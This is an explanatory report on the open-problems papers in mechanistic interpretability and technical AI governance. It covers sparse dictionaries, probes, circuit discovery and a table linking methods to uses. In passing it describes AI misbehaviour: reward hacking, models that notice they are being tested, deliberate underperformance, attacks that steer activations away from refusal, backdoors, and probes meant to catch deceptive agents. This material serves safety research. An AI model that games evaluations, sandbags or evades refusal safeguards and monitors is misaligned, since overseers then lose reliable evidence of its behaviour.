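# Open-problems papers in mechanistic interpretability and technical AI governance, and how they fit safety-wide research priorities

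## Open-problems papers and what it means for one problem to come first

An open-problems paper lists what a research field has not yet solved, and it usually has many authors. One has recently appeared in each of two fields concerned with the risks of artificial intelligence. Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations by which a neural network produces its behaviour. Technical AI governance covers technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI, such as ways to check what data a developer trained on or where a shipment of chips ended up. Both papers list more problems than any funder or laboratory can take on at once, so it matters whether some have to come first.

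*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) is the older of the two papers and is addressed to technical researchers and research funders who want to contribute to AI governance. Its 33 authors released it in July 2024, revised it in April 2025, and published it that year in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They sort the problems by what someone must be able to do (such as assess or verify) and what they do it to (such as data or computing hardware), and they call the result an "incomplete catalog". They take no position on whether the policies behind the problems are good, and they don't claim that solutions are feasible. They also say that solving every problem on the list would not solve AI governance.

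*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) followed in January 2025, with 29 authors. It describes itself as a forward-facing review of the field's methods, applications and place in society. It names its intended readers less plainly than the governance paper does, but it discusses which problems "the field may benefit from prioritizing", which suggests it is meant for interpretability researchers. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, put the text together on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a research funder.

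Sharkey and colleagues warn that their paper does not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author, and Reuel and colleagues say that authorship implies endorsement of their whole paper only for the two lead authors. Thirty people can agree that a problem is open much more easily than they can agree that it matters more than another, so such papers are probably better at listing problems than at ranking them.

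### The machine-learning terms

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple arithmetic units, usually arranged in layers. Numbers called parameters, or weights, determine how strongly each unit influences the next. Developers design a training process that repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the network's performance on its training data, rather than setting them by hand. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network computes a new series of intermediate numbers, called activations, for each input on the way to its output. A large language model is a very large neural network trained to predict text, and then usually trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

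Because training finds a network's parameters, its developers almost never know how it works. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to do a kind of clock arithmetic using Fourier transforms, a method from the mathematics of waves, where a person would have carried digits. Researchers worked out the network's method only afterwards.

The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, with most current work aimed at behaviour. An evaluation tests what a system can do or tends to do. Many evaluations use benchmarks, or standardised sets of tasks. One well-known benchmark grades models on software jobs that take a human professional seconds, minutes or hours. Some models now recognise when they are being tested, a weakness of evaluations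 that the Consensus discusses at some length. When Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of alignment.

Mechanistic interpretability and technical AI governance meet in model evaluation. Evaluators mostly see a model's outputs. Interpretability researchers look at the activations behind those outputs, and technical governance specialists ask who gets to run the evaluation and why others should believe the result.

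### What such a paper is for

AI safety had lists of this kind well before 2024. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, picked five problems that they considered "ready for experimentation today". Their concern was accidents, in which a designer has some task in mind and the system does unexpected harm in carrying it out. A fictional office-cleaning robot serves as the example throughout:

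- It knocks over a vase because that makes the cleaning quicker (negative side effects).
- It disables its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
- It has to tell a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone, though it can rarely ask the owner (scalable oversight).
- It experiments with mopping and puts the wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- It carries habits learned in an office onto a factory floor (distributional shift).

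"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" orders its problems by where the design went wrong. With side effects and reward hacking, the designer wrote down the wrong objective. With scalable oversight, the designer can recognise good behaviour but cannot practically check for it often. With safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is correct but the learning goes wrong. This order does not imply that reward hacking is more urgent than distributional shift, and Amodei and colleagues do not claim that it is.

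A paper like this gives newcomers a task of manageable size and gives everyone a shared name for it. It can also show funders where the gaps are. How much it changes what people do is harder to establish. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits *Concrete Problems* with turning philosophers' worries into a technical agenda, from which work on alignment, control and interpretability emerged. For interpretability this seems too generous, since Sharkey and colleagues cite attempts to interpret individual artificial neurons that go back to 2009.

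A list's headings can also draw attention away from problems that fit none of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) matches three of the five headings from the 2016 list with real failures. Its example for safe exploration is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The 2016 scheme would lead one to look for a fault in how the system learned, but American accident investigators blamed an inadequate safety culture at Uber, where managers could check on the people supervising the cars but rarely did. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a list may omit a problem, including a prerequisite for other problems, because it has no heading for it.

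### Four kinds of order

When someone writes that one problem comes before another, they may mean any of four things.

The order in which a paper presents problems does not indicate their importance. Reuel and colleagues made each section of their paper self-contained, so readers can start anywhere, and added a guide that directs cryptographers to some problems and hardware engineers to others.

Working order is the sequence in which someone carries out the steps of a method. Sharkey and colleagues describe one three-step method for studying a network: take it apart, describe what the parts do, and test the description. If the test fails, the researcher goes back and takes the network apart or describes its parts differently. Working order applies within a single piece of work, but different teams across a field can improve all three steps in the same year.

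One problem can depend on another as a prerequisite or as an enabler. Problem A is a prerequisite for problem B if nobody can solve B until A is solved. A is an enabler if solving it would make B easier but isn't necessary. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that A never gets solved and ask whether anyone could still solve B.

Whether A is a prerequisite for B or only an enabler often depends on which route to B people have in mind. If the only known method of proving where a chip sits relies on tamper-proof hardware, that hardware looks like a prerequisite for locating chips. If somebody then finds a method that works without it, the hardware was only an enabler. The standard of success matters too, since a rough estimate of B may need nothing from A while a guarantee needs a great deal. A prerequisite limits when people can finish B, but they can often start much earlier.

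A priority ranking is an explicit judgement that some problems deserve effort before others. Such rankings are uncommon. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues observed that "it is often unclear what problems to prioritize", then presented four broad areas without ranking them. A year later, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) made a rough attempt at a ranking. It gave twelve problems between one and three dots each for importance, neglectedness (how few people work on the problem) and tractability (how readily work on it pays off). Transparency, the heading nearest to interpretability, got three dots for importance and one each for the other two. It is fourth in the table because the table is arranged by subject area rather than by score.

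Dependencies between problems affect their ranking but don't determine it. A prerequisite for something important is itself important, but if ten well-funded teams already work on it, the next researcher may do more good elsewhere.

### Three invented problems

An imaginary small field has three open problems. It lacks a *detector* that can determine from a language model's activations whether the model is lying, a set of *examples* (transcripts that people have confirmed as lies or as honest statements), and a *reporting rule* for what developers must disclose about their models' honesty.

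Three people can reasonably put the same three problems, a detector, a set of examples and a reporting rule, in different orders. An author who lists them alphabetically puts the detector first, then the examples, then the reporting rule. An auditor checking one model collects examples first, runs the detector on them to see that it works on that model, and then fills in the report. A funder may see that three companies are already building detectors, that nobody is collecting examples, and that two lawyers could draft a reporting rule in a few months. He might reasonably pay for the rule first, the examples second and the detector last.

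The dependencies do not put these problems in a single order. Regulators could write the reporting rule now and leave the method of measurement open. A working detector would let them write a more precise rule, so the detector is an enabler for the rule. The detector and the examples seem to need each other. Nobody can check a detector without confirmed lies to test it on, but people can rarely tell from a transcript alone whether the model lied or was merely wrong, and they want the detector so that they can tell.

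If each problem had to be fully solved before the other, neither would ever be solved. In practice, researchers start with rough solutions. They train a model to lie so that they know when it is lying. From those few cases they build a crude detector, use it to sort harder transcripts, correct its mistakes by hand, and build a better detector from the corrected set. Because a rough solution to each problem is enough to make progress on the other, it makes no sense to ask which comes first.

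Specialists who build detectors may truthfully write that they cannot proceed without examples, while those who collect examples may write, just as truthfully, that they cannot proceed without detectors. Someone who reads only one group's papers will wrongly conclude that the other group's problem has to be solved first.

### The documents and the question

A paper about one subfield cannot settle how that subfield compares with the rest of AI safety. For this one needs sources that look beyond a single subfield, such as a survey of experts or a research agenda that covers many kinds of safety work. In order of appearance, the main documents are:

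- **July 2024:** Reuel and colleagues release the governance paper.
- **January 2025:** Sharkey and colleagues release the interpretability paper.
- **April 2025:** Reuel and colleagues revise theirs. In the same month comes *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an agenda that covers what its authors judge most important for a frontier AI company to invest in. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can.)
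- **May 2025:** *Expert Survey* (2025) ranks research areas in AI reliability and security. Its authors multiply the average rating for importance by the average rating for tractability.
- **July 2026:** *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* updates a statement that researchers, companies and government bodies first drew up in May 2025.

Some of the same people worked on several of these documents, so any agreement among them about what comes first is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be. Stephen Casper, for example, is an author of both open-problems papers and was a lead writer of the 2026 Consensus.

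This report covers how the two papers order problems, which of the four senses of "first" they use, and how experts and research organisations rate the two subfields beside other safety work.

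## How the mechanistic interpretability paper orders its methods

The interpretability paper's contributors work at 18 organisations, by Sharkey and colleagues' count. Six contributors list Apollo Research as their affiliation. Others come from the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from universities and from small research groups. Because Apollo merged everyone's views into a single text, readers usually can't tell whether a given sentence expresses a shared view or a compromise that nobody would have written alone.

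Several of the paper's authors helped to build the methods they criticise, which makes the criticism easier to believe. The paper's most damaging figures on the field's leading method come from a study of GPT-4 that Jeff Wu co-wrote and a study of GPT-2 that Neel Nanda co-wrote.

In their abstract, Sharkey and colleagues write that many open problems "require solutions before many scientific and practical benefits can be realized". This sentence presents the problems as prerequisites for those benefits, without ranking them. Any claim that one problem has to be solved before the others would most likely be in the paper's long section on methods, which covers reverse engineering and concept-based interpretability. Reverse engineering starts with the parts of a network and is used to work out what each one does, while concept-based interpretability starts with an idea people already have and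 is used to find the parts of the network that match it.

### Taking a network apart

Sharkey and colleagues consider reverse engineering necessary because networks often solve problems in ways that nobody would guess. Some image classifiers learned to recognise fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A researcher who searched such a network only for fins and scales would have missed this.

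Researchers use the three-step cycle described in the previous section: decomposition, description and validation. Whenever a description fails validation, they return to an earlier step.

Researchers spent years studying individual neurons, the obvious parts to start with. Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, have the same problem, and whole layers seem too coarse.

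The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, loosely, something the network keeps track of, such as whether a text is in French. A layer's activations are a list of numbers, and its number of dimensions is the length of that list. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks but stated that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

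*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with three colours in two dimensions. One way to fit them in is to draw red, green and blue as arrows of length 1 on a sheet of paper, 120 degrees apart. The network's current state is a point on the sheet, and the reading for red is how far that point lies along the red arrow.

- If only red is present, the reading for red is 1 and the readings for green and blue are −½. The network sets negative numbers to zero, as many networks do, and gets the right answer.
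- If red and green are both present, the readings are ½, ½ and −1. The network finds the right colours but at half strength.
- If all three are present, the arrows cancel out and every reading is zero.

Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at the same time. It also explains why older statistical tools, such as principal component analysis, fell out of favour for finding features. These tools cannot find more directions than there are dimensions, so they would find at most two of the three colours.

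Sparse dictionary learning is an attempt to find all three. A researcher runs a large amount of text through the model, records the activations at one layer, and trains a small two-layer network on the recordings. The first layer, the encoder, turns each set of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. These numbers are the latents. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from the latents. In the most familiar version, the sparse autoencoder, training makes the following quantity as small as possible, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set it out:

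L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where x̂ = Wz + b

Here x is the list of activations the researcher recorded, and z is the list of latents, none of them negative. W is a table of numbers with one column for each latent. Each column is a direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. The offset b is the same for every input, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between x and x̂, so it measures error. The term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents, which is small when most of them are zero. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy.

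As a side effect, the sparsity term pushes every latent towards zero, including those that should be large. Gao and colleagues dropped the term and trained on the reconstruction error alone. Their encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

The formula has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that sparse descriptions will also be understandable to people, and they often seem to be. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that its latents were easier to interpret than those of comparable methods. By January 2025, sparse dictionary learning was the most popular way to break a network into parts without deciding in advance what to look for.

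### The limits of sparse dictionaries in January 2025

Researchers can test a dictionary by replacing the model's real activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them, running the rest of the model, and measuring how much worse it predicts text.

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, did this for GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million latents. With the reconstruction substituted for the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute (pretraining is the first and longest stage of training). The same dictionary scored 98.2% on an older measure, whose baseline is a model with all activations at that layer set to zero. Zeroing the activations damages the model so badly that even a poor dictionary looks good beside it, so Gao and colleagues preferred the comparison with compute.

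A model trained with 10% of the compute has much more than 10% of the ability, because prediction improves slowly as compute grows. However, the dictionary covered only one layer, about five sixths of the way through the network. Replacing every layer would presumably have reduced performance further.

The other figures come from GPT-2 small, a much weaker model from 2019. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) gave it sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They measured how strongly the model preferred the right name to the wrong one. Sharkey and colleagues report that reconstructions cut performance by 10% when the dictionary was trained on text of this kind, and by 40% when it was trained on the full range of text. These results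 cover one small model and one kind of sentence, so I would not assume that dictionaries generally reduce performance by 40%.

Making the dictionary bigger reduces its errors, but this helps only up to a point. With enough latents, training could give every data point its own latent, and the reconstruction would be perfect but useless. Some researchers put whatever the dictionary misses into an extra "error node", which leaves that part of the model unexplained. Sharkey and colleagues are somewhat hopeful because Engels and colleagues could predict much of the error from the activations themselves. Dictionaries therefore seem to miss something systematic, which researchers may learn to capture.

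The compute needed to train sparse autoencoders is a further difficulty. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* puts it at orders of magnitude less than training the original model. Sharkey and colleagues are more pessimistic. Each layer needs its own dictionary, which typically has more parameters than the layer, and they knew of no public attempt to cover every part of a model. Both assessments can be right if the first applies to a few layers and the second to a whole network. Gao and colleagues also found that, within the GPT-4 family, larger models need larger dictionaries for the same accuracy. Up to 90% of their latents stopped responding to anything during training unless they took countermeasures, which cut the share to 7% in their largest dictionary.

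A dictionary's contents also depend on its training text. Kissane and colleagues, whom Sharkey and colleagues cite, found good latents representing the refusal of a harmful request in dictionaries trained on chat transcripts, but mostly not in those trained on general text. People had hoped that the method would find a network's basic units, which should not change with the training text. Sparsity can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues found that a concept with only two possible values split into many latents, most without a clear meaning.

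The objection that seems hardest to resolve is that a dictionary describes a model's activations but not how its weights compute them. Even with a perfect dictionary, which would show what information is present at each layer, a researcher would still have to work out how one layer turns that information into the next layer's. Two newer variants partly address this. Transcoders predict the next layer's activations from the current ones, and crosscoders handle several layers together.

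### Features without a definition

Researchers use dictionaries to look for features, but Sharkey and colleagues concede that nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of a feature. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, calls a feature interpretable if its values track the presence or absence of a single concept, and it specifies concepts by describing them in ordinary language. This is enough for labelling latents, but it doesn't help when a network relies on something people have no words for, which was the original reason for reverse engineering.

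It is also unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful. If it is merely useful, there may be better ways to divide a network than with dictionaries. Sharkey and colleagues suggest looking for them in theories of why networks generalise to data they have never seen. Several exist, but none had yet given interpretability researchers an object they could easily work with. Attempts to build on the mathematics of causality had not settled what a network's parts should be either.

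They also want more theory about how networks compute with features in superposition, since most existing work concerns how networks store them. Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network that can compute every task needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) summarises this result.

Sharkey and colleagues write that greater conceptual clarity is "needed to advance neural network decomposition", which sounds like a prerequisite. They later grant that progress is possible without these foundations and that "even confused concepts can be pragmatically useful". The second statement fits the record better, since OpenAI's researchers built a dictionary for GPT-4 without an agreed definition of what they were looking for and learned a good deal from its failures. Theory seems helpful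 here but not required, although the lack of it may explain why nobody can say when a decomposition is correct.

Better theory might also show how to train networks that are easy to take apart from the start. Developers could force activations into a discrete code, push most of the weights to zero, or divide a model into many small "experts" of which only a few run at a time. They could also modify a finished model by training it further, which costs less than starting again. Many earlier attempts produced models that performed worse, and superposition returned. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, suggests that this approach may stay impractical until developers have orders of magnitude more compute.

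If it did work, it would change the order of the problems. For models built this way, nobody would need a method for decomposing the network after training, but researchers would still have to describe the parts and test their descriptions.

### Describing the parts and testing the descriptions

The simplest way to describe a part is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and see what they have in common, but this can easily mislead. When Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people such examples for directions in BERT, an older language model, people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of text the examples came from. Sharkey and colleagues add that researchers can find plausible explanations even for directions picked arbitrarily. A plausible explanation of a part is therefore poor evidence that the part is real, and a mistake in decomposition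 can go unnoticed in the next step.

Interventions give better evidence. For example, a researcher runs a model on "the capital of France is", replaces some activations with those from "the capital of Italy is", and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, those activations help determine which city the model names. The experiment doesn't show how the model arrives at a city rather than some other kind of answer, because the correct answer to both prompts is a city.

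A description of what part of a network does is a hypothesis until somebody tests it, and Sharkey and colleagues say researchers have often treated such hypotheses as conclusions. A good description should predict how the network behaves on new inputs. In one strict test, Cammarata and colleagues removed the curve-detecting parts of an image network and substituted parts they had built by hand from their own explanation. Other researchers write a simple program, convert it into the weights of a network, and check whether an interpretability method recovers the program. The most demanding test is whether interpretability tools do a practical job better than other methods. In the trials run before the paper, the tools were not consistently useful.

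Testing comes last in the working order, but work on decomposition depends on it. Makelov and colleagues point out that nobody can check a dictionary against a model's true features, because nobody knows what they are. Researchers judge a decomposition indirectly, by whether the descriptions of its parts hold up. A better test would help them choose between dictionaries, and a better dictionary would give them descriptions more worth testing. Teams can start with rough versions of both and improve them. The lie detector and the confirmed lies in the previous section's invented field are related in a similar way.

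Researchers can also work on testing before they can decompose large models, because a network built from a known program has known parts. Methods that pass on these small networks may still fail on real ones. Sharkey and colleagues recommend pursuing scientific understanding and engineering results in parallel, which is hard to reconcile with finishing one step before starting the next.

### Starting from the concept

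Concept-based interpretability works in the opposite order, starting with a concept and looking for it in the model's activations without first taking the network apart. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents a film review as hostile. She labels a set of reviews hostile or friendly, runs them through the model, and records the activations. She then trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict the labels from the activations. If a linear probe succeeds, it also gives her a direction in activation space that correlates with hostility.

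Probes have two main weaknesses, according to Sharkey and colleagues. They need a concept defined well enough to label examples of it, so they can't reveal anything nobody thought to look for. They also detect correlations, so a probe may find hostility in activations that have no influence on what the model does next, or it may pick up something that merely accompanied hostility in the examples, such as short sentences. Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then check with interventions or other methods. But they allow that a correlation may be good enough if it holds on the data where people will use the probe.

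Researchers can also build concepts into a network during training. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, the network has to pass its information through a predefined set of concepts. This makes the concepts more likely to affect the output, but people still have to choose them.

The two approaches can help each other, for example when known concepts are used to test a decomposition. For their sentences about Mary and John, Makelov and colleagues made a dictionary by hand from the two names and their order, which they knew mattered. They compared it with dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders and found that the learned ones gave less control over the model's answers. They could build this standard only because people already understood the task, so a similar one would be harder to build for something like a model's long-term planning.

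### Circuits and automation

Circuit discovery combines both approaches. A researcher picks a task the model can do, which is a concept-based choice. She treats the network as a diagram of connected components and intervenes on them to see which ones matter for the task. She then guesses what each of these does and tests the guess. Finally, she checks whether the resulting circuit behaves like the full network and whether it contains anything unnecessary or leaves anything out.

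The sentences about Mary and John come from a well-known success of this kind. Wang and colleagues found that some attention heads in GPT-2 small detect the repeated name and others use this to exclude it, so a third group copies the remaining name into the answer. They divided the model into attention heads, which Sharkey and colleagues consider an imperfect division, but still learned something about how the model works.

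The successes may give too optimistic a picture, since researchers have mostly chosen tasks that looked easy. Sharkey and colleagues call this streetlight interpretability, after the person who looks for his keys where the light is good. They also cite Miller and colleagues, who found that a circuit can match a network's average behaviour on a task but match it poorly on individual examples. Their list of problems with circuit discovery introduces the flaws in decomposition with "Perhaps most importantly", one of the few places in the methods section where they rank one problem above others.

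Sharkey and colleagues are fairly explicit about order only when they discuss automation. Language models already write descriptions of neurons and latents, and researchers score each description by how well a person or a model can use it to predict when the neuron or latent will be active. A program called ACDC finds the components that matter for a given task, but people still have to work out what those components do. Sharkey and colleagues think that fully automating today's methods would not produce satisfactory explanations, so better methods are needed before full automation is worthwhile, though single steps can be automated without them.

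### Whether decomposition has to come first

Sharkey and colleagues call the correct decomposition of networks a central problem and give it about six pages, compared with four for description and two for validation. They lean towards decomposition, but they never tell researchers to solve it before working on the other problems.

A better decomposition of the network is an enabler rather than a prerequisite for three kinds of interpretability work. Even if nobody ever finds the right decomposition, a team looking for a concept it can already name could still train a probe and follow it up with interventions. A team trying to explain one behaviour could still make some progress with attention heads, as Wang and colleagues did. A team looking for things that nobody expected would need some way to divide the network without naming concepts in advance, but a flawed dictionary might reveal a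 few.

Decomposition becomes a prerequisite when the goal is completeness. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes an ambition called enumerative safety, which is to list all of a model's features in terms people can understand and so guarantee that the model will not, for example, deceive anyone. A list with gaps cannot support such a guarantee. *Toy Models of Superposition* says that reverse engineering requires "a property like decomposability", and this requirement matters most when the list must be complete. If a network lacks such a property, no improvement in method will supply it.

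In the September 2025 journal version, Sharkey and colleagues call for very different approaches, such as decomposing a network's parameters instead of its activations. They also acknowledge that complete reverse engineering may never succeed, even with a correct decomposition, because the parts could be too numerous or too complicated for anyone to use. Similar worries have led some neuroscientists to study how a brain learns rather than the mechanisms it ends up with.

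## What the mechanistic interpretability paper says each use requires

Researchers can do something useful with part of a network without understanding all of it. For most applications, Sharkey and colleagues say how good the methods would have to be. They think some uses are already possible, while others need far more understanding than anyone has.

### The axes of progress

They define four axes along which methods can improve:

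- Decomposition versus description. Methods of decomposition differ in how well they divide a network along the lines of its real structure. Descriptions differ in depth. A shallow one links a component to inputs or outputs, perhaps only by correlation, while a deep one explains how the component works with others inside the network. Some goals need little or no progress in either, and others need a lot.
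- Extent of decomposition or description. A single feature or circuit is enough for some goals. Others may require the entire model.
- Extent of the task distribution, meaning the range of situations in which researchers understand the model. Monitoring for one kind of behaviour might need only a narrow range, but a mathematical proof of safety might need all of it.
- Understanding after training or during it. The mechanisms of a finished model may be enough, or researchers may also have to know how those mechanisms change as the model learns.

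The first axis is really two, because a method can get better at dividing a network while the descriptions of its parts stay shallow.

### Monitoring and auditing

A white-box evaluation examines a model's internals as well as its answers. This could expose a model that deliberately underperforms on a test. Sharkey and colleagues think such evaluations are "likely feasible today", even with shallow descriptions of a few components. It may be hard to tell a feature that recognises deception from a mechanism that causes it, but a tool that flags both will still catch the mechanism. It will also raise false alarms, since it may flag a model that reads a fraudulent email to warn its user as well as a model that writes one.

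Today's interpretability methods also work for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Arditi and colleagues found a direction in activation space that chat models rely on when they refuse harmful requests. Lin and colleagues then searched for prompts that keep the model's activations away from that direction. Understanding whole mechanisms better might make such attacks more effective.

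Mechanistic anomaly detection is more demanding. It is meant to detect when a model produces an output for abnormal reasons, even if nobody can say what those reasons are. Sharkey and colleagues write that it "primarily requires progress in decomposition methods", because researchers have to know what counts as a single mechanism before they can call one unusual. Sparse dictionaries show which latents are active, but the mechanisms lie in the network's parameters.

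Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, found a way around this. They begin with a trusted set of inputs that the model handles normally. They then alter the model's parameters slightly, many times over, and record how much each alteration disturbs the model's answers. If two inputs rely on the same machinery, the same alterations should disturb both. In the simplest version, the score for a new input x is

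score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

Here w stands for the altered parameters, ŷ is the answer the original model gave to x, and ℓ is the loss, which measures how badly the altered model predicts an answer. The correlation is computed across all the alterations. A low score means nothing in the trusted set explains the model's answer, so x is suspicious.

Their main test was on backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and that a trigger in the input sets off. On a standard rating of defences for image models, the method averaged 0.93 over seven attacks and four datasets, and the next best scored 0.83. For language models its AUROC was above 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method still worked on models that attackers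 had trained to look normal to detectors that read activations. Many earlier detectors read activations, including some in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) that learn what a model's activations look like on trusted prompts.

Decomposition therefore seems to help anomaly detection but not to be required for it. Sharkey and colleagues were right to look for mechanisms in the parameters, but Keenan and colleagues detected anomalies without separating one mechanism from another. However, their evidence beyond planted backdoors is only preliminary, and a model that came to deceive people on its own might be harder to catch.

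### Control

Developers mostly control models with techniques that draw little on interpretability. An exception is activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, thought to represent some concept, to the model's activations as it runs. Steering works moderately well with basic methods, and better decomposition reduces the side effects.

Unlearning means removing knowledge or abilities, such as how to make a biological weapon, while leaving the rest of the model intact. Editing means changing what a model knows, which is harder than deleting it. Sharkey and colleagues write that progress on both may depend on better decomposition, and that strong descriptions "will be necessary" to change one thing without disturbing others. They take the flaws later found in ROME, a well-known editing technique, as a sign that nobody had yet located the right components to edit. They also concede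 that pieces of knowledge may belong to large, overlapping mechanisms, in which case no decomposition method would isolate them neatly.

Several interpretability studies suggest that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, mostly makes shallow changes to what the model has already learned. This is a concern for control because training a model to refuse harmful requests may then be easy to undo, and experiments with further fine-tuning support this.

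### Prediction

Sharkey and colleagues set the highest requirements for methods used to predict what a model will do in untested situations. The strongest such prediction is that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave, which they say requires substantial progress in both decomposition and description.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes narrower claims as more feasible in the near term. If researchers could find all of a network's components, even basic descriptions of them might show that none concerns biological weapons, and therefore that the model probably can't explain how to build one. Such claims need less detailed descriptions, but they still depend on finding every component, and it is very uncertain whether researchers can.

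Formal verification would require proving mathematically that a model has some property on every input in a given distribution. Gross and colleagues proved bounds on the accuracy of a one-layer network trained on an artificial task, and even that was very difficult. Doing the same for a large general model is well beyond current interpretability. For an agent that acts in the world, the proof would also need a mathematical model of the agent's surroundings, which may not exist.

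Predicting which new abilities a model will acquire is the one use that clearly depends on the last axis. Sharkey and colleagues say that better decomposition and description won't be enough for this, and that researchers must be able to describe how mechanisms change throughout training. One early lead is that induction heads, a kind of circuit built from attention heads, appear around the time a model gets better at learning from examples in its prompt. Another need they mention fits none of their four axes. Most interpretability methods explain a single prediction, usually of the next word, but many abilities take a series of steps.

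### The remaining uses

The other four uses have much looser requirements. Understanding a model could show developers which computations it can skip, reducing the compute needed to run it, and could help them choose better training data.

Extracting knowledge from models, sometimes called microscope AI, means training a network on scientific or other data and then studying the network to see what it learned. This has worked to some extent. Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing system, and taught them to grandmasters. Deeper insights will need better methods, and Sharkey and colleagues say that a shortage of people who know machine learning, interpretability and the scientific subject equally well also limits progress.

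Most interpretability research has covered only one kind of image network and two kinds of text model, best known from BERT and GPT. Some methods carry over to newer designs, but nobody knows how many of the conclusions do. Every use of interpretability depends on this carryover, since a monitor that works on one design is of little help if developers switch to another.

Finally, people might work with a model's internals directly. One proposal is a dashboard that shows a chatbot's users which internal features are influencing its answer, with a warning when a dangerous one becomes active.

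### The uses set against the axes

In the table, "needs" marks a requirement that Sharkey and colleagues state, often hedged with "may" or "might". "Helps" marks a benefit they state, and "probably" marks an inference from their text. The first axis spans two columns.

| Use | Decomposition | Description | Share of the network | Range of tasks | Changes during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
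| White-box evaluation | Needs nothing new | Needs only correlations | Needs only parts | Needs a narrow range | Probably not needed |
| Anomaly detection | Needs progress | Needs little depth | Probably most of it | Probably all normal use | Probably not needed |
| Red-teaming | Helps | Helps | Probably parts | Probably narrow | Probably not needed |
| Steering | Helps | Helps | Probably parts | Probably wide, to find side effects | Probably not needed |
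| Unlearning and editing | Needs progress | Needs strong descriptions | Probably parts | Probably wide, to find side effects | Probably not needed |
| Ruling out all deliberate misbehaviour | Needs substantial progress | Needs substantial progress | Probably all | Probably all | Probably not needed |
| Ruling out one kind of misbehaviour | Needs every component | Needs only the basics | Needs all | Probably all | Probably not needed |
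| Formal verification | Needs far more than today | Needs far more than today | Probably all | Needs all | Probably not needed |
| Predicting new abilities | Helps, but is not enough | Helps, but is not enough | Probably large circuits | Probably wide | Needs this |
| Better training and inference | Helps | Probably helps | Probably parts | Probably narrow | Helps |
| Extracting knowledge | Probably helps | Helps | Probably parts | Probably narrow | Probably not needed |
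| Wider model families | Probably needs methods that transfer | Probably needs methods that transfer | Probably depends on the use | Probably depends on the use | Probably depends on the use |
| Human interaction | Probably nothing new | Probably accurate labels | Probably parts | Probably wide | Probably not needed |

Only 17 of the table's 65 entries are stated requirements, and six of those are that little or nothing new is needed. The table is a partial dependency map because it connects methods to uses but hardly ever one use to another, so readers can't use it to decide whether to finish monitoring before starting on control. The paper also gives no way to measure amounts such as "substantial progress" in decomposition, so a research team could not tell when its progress was enough.

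### A monitor for deceptive reasoning

Suppose a developer wants a monitor that raises an alarm as soon as an AI agent reasons deceptively. The nearest row in the table is white-box evaluation, which suggests the developer could build this monitor now, with shallow descriptions of part of the network.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built something close to this. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model had reason to believe was false, and trained probes on about 153,000 of them. Their most elaborate probe is a small neural network that reads activations from six layers. After each action by the agent, they insert a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", followed by a prewritten "Yes" or "No". The monitor raises an alarm if, by the probe's scores, "No" looks much more like a lie than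 "Yes".

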